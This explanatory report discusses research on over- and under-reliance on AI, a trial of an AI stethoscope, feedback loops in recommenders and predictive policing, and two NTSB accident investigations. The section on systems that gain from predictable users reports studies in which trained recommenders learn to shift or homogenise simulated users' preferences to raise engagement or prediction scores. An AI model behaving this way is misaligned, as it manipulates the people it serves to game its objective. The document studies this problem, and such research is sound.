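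Even a good estimate of p can go out of date. A supplier may update the software, or the company may start sending staff to countries whose receipts the software can't read. Suppose the error rate jumps from 0.5% to 4% while the clerk is checking one claim in 20 at random. On average, 625 more claims will go through before the clerk catches an error, and about 25 of them will be wrong. A clerk who checked everything would catch the first error after about 31 claims. The amount of routine checking that is worthwhile depends partly on how quickly the software could get worse, which the clerk's past experience may not reveal.

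These problems suggest different reasons why someone might check too little. In a 2012 paper discussed by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones of LR Scandpower proposed replacing the label "complacency" with two plainer ideas, not perceiving a risk and being willing to tolerate it. In the expense example, "complacent" could describe both a clerk who thinks the error rate is 0.5% when it is 4% and a clerk who knows the true rate but doesn't care about the company's losses. The first needs better information, while the second needs a different incentive.

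### Losing faith in an algorithm

The best-known evidence of excessive distrust is *Algorithm Aversion*, by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015). In most of the experiments, participants had to use information from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. They could tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, in some experiments their own. The model was more accurate, but participants who had watched it make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

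Losing some confidence in a forecaster after a mistake is reasonable, because a mistake is evidence about the error rate. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were wrong to lose confidence in the forecasting model faster than in the human forecaster, because the human made larger errors.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told the same advice came from other people. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

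These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the studies differed in two ways. Logg and colleagues' participants never learned how accurate the algorithm had been, so they could rely only on their general expectations of algorithms, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against the model after seeing it err. The participants also faced different choices. Moving an estimate partway towards advice is a smaller commitment than giving up one's own judgement and staking a bonus on a model. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

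Whether people prefer AI to a human also depends on the task. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Xin Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies and concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and don't think the decision needs tailoring to an individual. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer a human. This helps explain why someone might welcome an AI that detects fraud but object to one that chooses a patient's treatment.

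More checking can make supervisors reluctant to use an AI that still performs better than they do, because checking exposes its errors. A supervisor who catches three errors in 1,000 scans has good reason to keep checking, but not to ignore the AI.

### What overruling costs

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to measure how well people and AI perform together. They used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

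| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI clearly helped people, but on average a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The pair did better than either alone when the person was the better judge, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

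That last figure is the strongest evidence that underreliance does harm. In some tasks, the AI answers first and its answer stands unless the person changes it. If the person accepts a wrong answer, the pair does no worse on that case than the AI alone. The pair can do worse overall only if the person's changes introduce more errors than they fix. Overreliance therefore can't explain why pairs do worse than the AI in such tasks, although it does explain why they don't do better.

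The figures describe how people worked with the AI of 2020 to 2023. AI now outperforms people on many more tasks, so the −0.54 result is probably relevant to more of them, but researchers would have to measure the effect again to know its present size. Average performance can also hide the errors that matter most. A radiologist who wrongly changes ten of the AI's correct answers on trivial matters but catches one fatal mistake lowers their combined score, even though patients benefit greatly overall.

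### Distrusting an AI and deferring to it

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that people who say they distrust AI do not necessarily reject its output. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, already marked 5 out of 10, and asked what mark the work deserved. They randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI.

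The mark was always wrong. About half of the teachers saw work with four of the five answers correct, which deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh. The others saw work with only one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The teachers had a checklist showing which answers were correct.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and regions, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

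The label affected teachers' corrections less than the mark itself did. Even when the page almost gave them the right answer, teachers removed only about half of a three-point error if the mark was too harsh, whoever they thought had given it, and even less if it was too lenient.

The teachers rated the AI marker below the human one, and on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students' work. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

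Why the teachers deferred is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the effect to the AI's perceived ability, on the theory that a harsh mark makes a marker look competent. But they report that teachers rated the human marker as more able in the harsh case too, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after settling on a mark, so some may have been justifying their decision.

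The optimal-checking argument doesn't excuse the teachers, because the error was large and the checklist made it easy to find, so checking took very little effort. However, no real student was affected, and the teachers' only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey, so they had little reason to be careful.

The experiment also had no correct marks for anyone to reject, so it could detect overreliance but not underreliance. Dietvorst and colleagues used a model that was always the better forecaster, so they could detect little except underreliance. Neither design shows which failure is more common at work. To find out, researchers would need to mix right and wrong output in realistic proportions and count both kinds of mistake.

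### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

People can also fail to benefit from a machine by not using it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 205 British general practices. Researchers gave 96 randomly chosen practices a stethoscope that records the heart for 15 seconds and uses AI to look for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease. The other 109 practices carried on as usual.

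After a year, practices with the device had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without it (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Offering doctors the stethoscope made no detectable difference, and a substantial gain is very unlikely. The 972 clinicians who used it examined 12,725 patients, about one a month per clinician. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or were using it infrequently after 12 months.

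Kelshiker, one of the researchers, told Medcalf in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that use declined in some practices because the device added steps to routine care and worked poorly with electronic health records. In terms of the checking rule, consulting the AI took too much effort, and persuading doctors to trust it more wouldn't have fixed that.

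It is harder to establish whether patients lost anything. Patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the other practices. If the device caused that difference, the doctors who gave it up missed many treatable cases. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this comparison no longer has the protection of randomisation. It includes only about half of the patients examined with the device, because the researchers couldn't link the records of the rest, and it depends on how well they matched the included patients with patients in the other practices.

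The matching had to correct for large differences between patients. Under the trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, clinicians used the device at their own discretion, so they could choose patients whose hearts they were already worried about. A reader's comment on StatsChat quotes the paper as saying that patients examined with the device were older and more likely to have high blood pressure and kidney disease, all of which make heart trouble more likely with or without AI.

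The device also raised many false alarms. According to the British Heart Foundation, two-thirds of the people it flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or scan. That may be acceptable if it means finding a serious disease early, but it adds to the burden of using the device, and a busy doctor could reasonably have decided that it wasn't worth the trouble. To find out whether that doctor was right, researchers would have to randomly choose which patients with symptoms get the AI examination, and then follow all of them.

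## The view that systems optimised on people's choices narrow those choices

Unlike the radiologist's AI, a recommender learns from the people who use it, and some computer scientists argue that this tends to narrow users' choices. They rely on mathematics and simulation, which show that this could happen on real platforms but not that it does. Because a recommender gets feedback only on the items it shows, one that shows more of whatever got the most responses can turn a small early lead into a large one, even when the leading item is no better than the rest.

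### How one click can decide the outcome

Suppose a music service has two equally good songs, and listeners play each song half the times they see it. The service shows each listener only the song with more plays so far, choosing at random when the two are tied. Both start with no plays. Eventually a listener plays one of them, say song A. A now leads by one play, so the service shows A to every later listener, and song B can't catch up because nobody sees it. After 1,000 more listeners, A has about 500 plays and B still has none, which looks like an overwhelming preference for A.

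This rule can also lock in the worse song. If listeners would play B 60% of the time and A only 50%, A still has a 45% chance of getting the first play, and therefore all the later ones.

A gentler rule shows each song in proportion to its plays. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Each colour represents a song and each ball a play, with one notional play per song at the start so that both can appear. The first real play raises a song's share from a half to two-thirds. After 100 plays, one more moves the share by only about half a percentage point. The share therefore settles at a level that depends largely on early luck.

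Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use a theorem by Henrik Renlund that describes the final share exactly. If the songs start with a and b notional plays, A's final share is a random draw from the distribution Beta(a, b), in which the probability density at a share x is proportional to

x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1).

With one notional play each, this expression is the same for every x, so every final share is equally likely, and one of the two songs ends up with more than 90% of the plays one time in five. With ten notional plays each, early luck matters less, and the final share lands within 11 percentage points of a half about two times in three.

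Both rules go wrong because they count plays without adjusting for how often each song was shown. Suppose the service showed B to one listener in ten and A to the rest. After 1,000 showings, A would have about 450 plays and B about 50, but both would have a play rate of 50%. Comparing these rates, while continuing to show both songs, would reveal that they were equally good.

### Patrols that find crime where they go

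Ensign and colleagues built their urn model to study predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. In their simplest version, one officer visits one of two districts each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes on record in each. Any crime the officer finds goes on the record. Nobody records crime in the other district that day, so the feedback is selective.

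If the two districts have the same amount of crime, this is a slower version of the Pólya urn, and the long-run split of patrols depends on the initial records and luck. If one district has even slightly more crime, the model eventually sends every patrol there. In Ensign and colleagues' example, an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to one district and an 11% chance in the other. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would split 48% to 52%, instead of the 0% to 100% split that the model approaches.

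That limit can take extremely long to approach. Leaving chance aside, the urn's equations imply that moving from an even split to 40–60 would take a 58-fold increase in the first district's crime record, and reaching 10–90 would take an increase of about 3.5 billion-fold. For districts this similar, the initial records would matter far more than the runaway over any realistic period. The runaway is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records. Once a district's last record has expired, the model never sends an officer there again.

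Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California, and let 1% of the records expire each round. One district started with 609 recorded incidents and the other with 379. The districts had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, so patrols in proportion to crime would go to the first district 57% of the time, but the simulation ended up sending all patrols there.

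Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. When the researchers weighted residents' reports and officers' discoveries equally, the model still settled on the wrong split, but the first district's calculated share was only about 60%. A complete runaway therefore requires software that learns almost entirely from what officers find. That is more plausible for drug offences, which seldom have a victim to report them, than for burglary.

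The proposed correction is to discard a larger share of the crimes officers discover in the places they visit more often. Suppose two districts have equal crime, an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits, and the first district gets 90% of the visits. Over 1,000 visits, the officer records about 90 crimes in the first district and 10 in the second. The software then discards 90% of the first district's records and 10% of the second's, which leaves about nine in each. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, this filter moved wildly fluctuating predictions close to the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. A police force could apply the filter without access to the program's internal workings.

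The filter throws away 82 of the 100 records in this example. It also corrects for where officers go but not for what they notice. If officers recorded twice the share of offences in one district as in the other, the filtered data would still double that district's apparent crime rate relative to the other's. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might not work where crime records misrepresent the true rates.

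### When a prediction changes what it predicts

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. Music plays and police records are examples of such outcomes. In the paper's main example, a bank judges a borrower likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank will later evaluate its model on data that the model helped to produce.

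Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people generate when that model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a piece of data z. Retraining chooses the settings that do best, on average, on the data produced under the previous model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on its own data gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

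ε < γ/β.

ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best settings, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or settings change. Retraining converges if people don't react too strongly to the model. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

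When people react too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining the model may never make it settle. A navigation app that predicts a jam might send so many drivers elsewhere that the road stays clear. The retrained app would then predict a clear road, and the drivers would come back and jam it. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy example in which the model alternates in this way forever.

A stable model can still be a bad one, as a version of their coin-tossing example shows. Suppose some listeners would choose jazz over folk 70% of the time if the service forecast an even split. For every ten percentage points the forecast rises above 50%, the service displays jazz more prominently, which makes them choose it two points more often. The service learns to forecast 70%, and this raises the actual figure to 74%. Retraining raises the forecast to 74% and the actual figure to 74.8%, and with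 further retraining both converge on 75%. The forecast is then exactly right, and more retraining will never reveal that the service caused part of the preference.

Another forecast is more accurate than the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss on the data that results from its own use. In this example, that model forecasts 83.3%, and listeners choose jazz 76.7% of the time. The forecast is too high, but its average squared error is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the stable forecast. Its error is lower because it pushes listeners further towards jazz, which makes their choices more predictable.

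Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the model's influence is weak. This is reassuring if the goal is low prediction error, but neither model accounts for what the listeners would have wanted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly questions the value of predictors that shape outcomes while making predictions computationally indistinguishable from what then happens.

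Performative prediction covers feedback in general, including feedback that widens choice. If the listeners grew tired of jazz as the service promoted it, so that each ten points of forecast above 50% lowered the actual figure by two points, retraining would settle at 66.7%, closer to an even split than the 70% they started with. The theory therefore predicts narrowing only with a further assumption about how people respond.

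### Retraining when tastes stay the same

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed and who favoured items near the top of a list. In each round, ten new items appeared and each user picked one item they hadn't picked before. Users had a good idea of how much they would enjoy each item, but they chose the second item on the list over the first only if it looked at least 74% more appealing.

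Chaney and colleagues measured narrowing with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items that two users both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Because people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, the researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

Recommenders trained only once briefly raised the overlap between similar users' choices slightly above the ideal level. When the researchers retrained the recommenders every round on all the choices so far, overlap rose above that level and kept rising, without a corresponding increase in how much users enjoyed their choices. This happened with every method except random recommendation. When the researchers compared users at random instead, recommending the most popular items to everyone caused the most overlap, and matching items'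 attributes to each user's tastes caused the least.

Users who lost the most enjoyment compared with the ideal generally had the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that recommenders steer people with unusual tastes towards choices that suit others. The correlation fits that explanation, but unusual tastes could also cause both the overlap and the loss of enjoyment, because a recommender may model them badly.

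The recommender could influence simulated users' choices only through the order of its list, so all of these results depend on the effect of list position. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted the choices to correct for this influence, which both increased enjoyment and reduced overlap. The narrowing was reversible because the users' tastes had never changed.

### When exposure changes interest

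Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the tastes change too. They separate the filter bubble, which is the limited selection that a system shows, from the echo chamber, in which repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a person's interest. The simplest version of their model gives a user's interest μ in an item after each showing as

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b.

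If k is positive, interest moves away from a balance point at −b/k at an increasing rate. With k = 0.05, its distance from that point doubles about every 14 showings. With k = −0.05, the distance halves about every 14 showings, so interest returns to the balance point however often the item appears. Jiang and colleagues also prove a more general result that allows for random variation. If the item keeps appearing indefinitely, interest goes to an extreme when it tends to rise if already high and fall if already low, by at least some minimum amount.

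Under those conditions, even random recommendations push a user's interests to extremes, and the choice of recommender affects only how fast this happens. In the main simulation, each recommender repeatedly chose 5 of 100 items to show one user, over 5,000 steps. All except the random one soon concentrated on the five items in which clicks increased the user's interest most. A perfectly accurate recommender, given the user's actual current interests, narrowed them faster than two that had to learn them from clicks.

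Exploration, which means showing some items that don't look like the best choice, had mixed effects. Adding a little randomness to the perfectly informed recommender sped up the narrowing, because it uncovered items that the user could become hooked on even faster. More randomness slowed it down. For recommenders that explored, a steady supply of new items was better protection. One that had to try every new item stopped the drift to extremes even when the catalogue grew slowly. Another, which explored new items less, needed the catalogue to grow in proportion to time. The perfectly informed recommender drove interests to extremes at every growth rate tested.

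Psychological research gives some support for a positive k, at least at first. According to *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), people tend to like things more as they encounter them more often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. The paper cites research on advertising and audiovisual content in which each extra exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

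An effect of 0.2 points per exposure can't continue for long, since it would take someone from the middle of the scale to the top in 15 exposures. The same work models hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to a pleasure and enjoy it less, and this counteracts runaway interest. In a later thesis, *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, Curmei (2024) reports that simulations based on these different effects behave differently. A simulation of changing tastes is therefore weak evidence about real users unless its psychological assumption is right for them.

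### Systems that gain from predictable users

In Jiang and colleagues' model, most of the recommenders were optimised only for the next click, and the change in the user's interests was a side effect. Other researchers ask whether training could favour a recommender because it changes its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It could make them easier to predict by altering their interests or by driving away the people whose clicks are hard to predict. Neither requires any intention to manipulate, because training keeps whatever scores well.

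The time horizon matters because changing someone's tastes often reduces engagement at first. Suppose a listener plays 60% of the folk songs a service offers and 50% of the jazz, but would play 80% of the jazz after being offered 20 jazz songs in a row. A service optimised only for the next play always offers folk, and gets 60 plays from 100 songs. One optimised for total plays over all 100 songs offers only jazz, and gets 10 plays from the first 20 songs and 64 from the other 80, for a total of 74. Changing the listener's tastes yields more plays over any horizon longer than 30 songs.

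In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated this kind of incentive. They argue that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content suits them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones. They compared a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement with a myopic one, which considered only the present and so had no incentive to shift preferences. The long-term recommender drove the simulated users' preferences to a single point, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree.

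Carroll and colleagues judged whether a shift was unwanted by comparing it with how preferences would have changed under random recommendations, which they treated as roughly natural. By their measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for unnatural shifts. But the penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome, such as acquiring a taste for opera, if random recommendations would not produce them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that this problem is hard to avoid. It compares eight ways to define what a system should aim for when it can influence what people want, and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

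Krueger and colleagues devised a small test of whether designers can avoid the incentive by judging a system only on immediate results. A program has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each is best for the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. If that number's variance is normally 1, the bad prediction adds about 0.25 to the current step's squared error and reduces the next step's by 1.

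Under ordinary training, the programs did not use this opportunity to make their own task easier. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that runs several copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had made their task easier now scored well and were copied, so the programs often learned to make the bad prediction. In a simulated news recommender, the same technique made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Moving the copies between different groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own influence, solved the problem in the small tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

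Both teams simulated users who could be influenced, so their results show that training can exploit this susceptibility, but not how susceptible real users are. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders cause manipulative or undesirable shifts in users' preferences in practice.

### More variety for each person, less between people

The difference between individual and collective diversity is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose four listeners each play ten songs before and after a music service starts recommending artists:

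| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 by artist A | 5 by A, 5 by B |
| Ben | 10 by artist B | 5 by A, 5 by B |
| Cal | 10 by artist C | 5 by A, 5 by B |
| Dee | 10 by artist D | 5 by A, 5 by B |
| Artists that each listener plays | 1 | 2 |
| Artists that anybody plays | 4 | 2 |

Individual diversity has doubled because each listener has discovered somebody new, but collective diversity has fallen sharply because artists C and D have lost their audience. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

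Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, found this effect in simulated visits to restaurants, shops and other places in New York. They started with the real movements of 1,083 people, then simulated about three months in which the recommender retrained every week. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a person follows a recommendation instead of choosing alone, from 0 to 100%. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every place gets the same number of visits and approaches 1 when a few places get nearly all of them.

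With every recommender tested, higher adoption led people to spread their own visits more evenly. The effect on the whole city depended on the recommender. Under MultiVAE, which uses deep learning to infer people's tastes, the average individual Gini coefficient fell from about 0.2 with no adoption to 0.09 with full adoption, but the coefficient for the whole city rose by 47% to 0.7 as visits converged on popular places in central Manhattan. ItemKNN, an older method that recommends places similar to those a person has already visited, slightly reduced concentration across the city. Results for Tokyo were similar, and retraining MultiVAE daily instead of weekly made little difference.

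Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, ran a similar simulation with Amazon purchases and Last.fm music plays, retraining eight recommenders every month for two years. On the Amazon data, higher adoption usually concentrated demand on fewer products. With SpectralCF, a method that looks for patterns in the whole network of users and products, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Three of the recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between users. The effects were much smaller on the music data, where overlap rose by at most about 15%, probably because listeners had far more artists to choose from and shared few of them to begin with.

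Within each simulation, individual diversity fell month after month. At the end of the two years, it was generally higher in simulations with higher adoption, clearly so for music and only mildly for Amazon. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that this apparent gain is an illusion created by comparing adoption rates at one moment instead of following people over time.

This conclusion goes too far. The reported decline occurred at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so something other than the recommender must cause at least part of it. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing people who use it with people who don't over the same period. In that comparison, users generally ended up with more diverse choices.

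Barlacchi and colleagues calculate each person's Gini coefficient only over the items that person has chosen, so it measures how evenly people divide their choices, not how many different things they choose. Ana, in the table, would score 0 (perfectly even) both before and after, although she now plays twice as many artists. Conversely, music listeners' scores improved under SpectralCF mainly because they divided their plays differently among artists they already knew.

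### What people would do without the recommender

Both 2026 simulations need a rule for how people choose when they ignore the recommender, and that rule strongly affects whether recommendations seem to broaden or narrow their choices. In the city simulation, people who choose alone tend to return to places they know, especially the ones they have visited most. Someone who has been to 50 places returns to a familiar one about 74% of the time. Almost any recommender would make such a person's visits more even. If the simulated people had strongly preferred new places, the same recommendations might have narrowed their choices.

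In the shopping and music simulation, people who choose alone pick from a list that is 40% globally popular items, 40% items they have often chosen before and 20% random unfamiliar ones. Items that are popular one month go on more people's lists the next, which creates a feedback loop. This loop probably explains much of the decline in individual diversity when no one uses the recommender.

Each simulation also keeps the adoption rate fixed, so the simulated listener follows the recommendations as often after two years of hearing the same few artists as on the first day. Real listeners might get bored and look elsewhere, which would weaken the loop, or they might lose the habit of looking for music themselves, which would strengthen it.

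## Does complacency explain real accidents and everyday approvals?

In the flight-simulator experiments, the researchers decided when the automation would fail and knew what each participant missed. After a real accident, investigators have to reconstruct both. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has done this in detail for a cruise ship that ran aground in 1995 and a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. In both cases, it blamed the people supervising the automation and the companies that had put them in that position. The evidence on AI agents that ask permission to act covers far more decisions, but nobody has checked which of those decisions were wrong.

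### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to its GPS antenna came loose about an hour later. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and compass heading and ignores wind and current. Wind and sea pushed the ship off its route by about half a nautical mile an hour, and after a day and a half it was 17 miles too far west.

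When the failure occurred, the receiver only chirped for one second and displayed SOL and DR in small characters on a screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer hadn't programmed the autopilot to read that mark, so the autopilot steered by the estimates as if they came from satellites. Another alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. After the failure, both positions were calculated from the same speed and compass readings, so they always matched.

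The officers had many chances to notice. They plotted the ship's position every hour with coordinates from the receiver, but all of them testified that they hadn't seen the letters on its screen. Loran-C, a separate navigation system that used radio signals from land, would have given them the true position. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship drifted steadily, the gap should have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C was faulty, and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. Someone had also left the depth alarm on its harbour setting, which disabled it. On its usual setting, it might have warned the crew 40 minutes before the grounding.

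At about 6.45 p.m., the chief officer's radar showed an object where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. He couldn't see it through the glare of the setting sun, and it was probably a different buoy, one that marked a wreck. The second officer took over at 8 p.m. and never saw the next buoy, but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. At 10.25 p.m. the ship hit a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

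The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge and the second officer's failure to act on what the lookouts told him. It also blamed the design of the bridge system and the cruise line's training. The autopilot's manufacturer offered classroom and simulator courses, but the owner had bought none, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line.

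Checking too little was only part of what went wrong. The officers plotted more than 30 positions, and the captain came to the bridge repeatedly, looked at the plots and asked about both buoys. But the plots all came from the broken GPS, and the officers' answers about the buoys depended on it too. Plotting twice as often would not have revealed the error, but one careful look at Loran-C on the last afternoon would have.

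### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo fitted with an experimental driving system from Uber. One employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras:

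| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
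| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay before any braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing where there was no pedestrian crossing. They had added the one-second delay to stop the car braking violently for false alarms, but the system did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

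Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. The standard braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction. The road was lit and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time.

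The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Its managers rarely watched the video from inside the cars, although they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules in the little they watched over 11 months.

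### Is "complacency" an explanation?

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel use complacency as their main example of a bad explanation in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). A folk model, in their sense, replaces one label with another without breaking it down into anything more measurable. Nobody can prove such a model wrong, and people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for. If an investigator says that the ship's officers missed the warning because they were complacent, and the only evidence of their complacency is that they missed the warning, the explanation is circular. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, warns that the word gives an "illusion of understanding".

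The label "complacency" can also shift blame from designers to operators, as Moray and Inagaki complained. An investigator who concludes only that the officers were complacent will recommend more vigilance and overlook design faults, such as an alarm that nobody heard because it wasn't connected.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to this line of criticism in 2008. They defended the related concepts of situation awareness (knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and distinguish them from how well a person performs. Complacency was not one of the three, but the same defence works for it when researchers record where people look as well as what they miss. Bagheri and Jamieson did this with an eye-tracker, and some of their results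 counted against the complacency theory, which shows that the theory can be falsified.

This reply justifies studying complacency in experiments, but an accident report still needs evidence of poor monitoring, apart from the accident itself, before it can use the word.

In the Tempe crash, the recordings show that the operator was not dividing her attention sensibly for a prototype on a public road. Cameras recorded her gaze throughout the trip. Twenty-three minutes before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing went wrong. During her final five seconds of looking down, the car covered about 325 feet.

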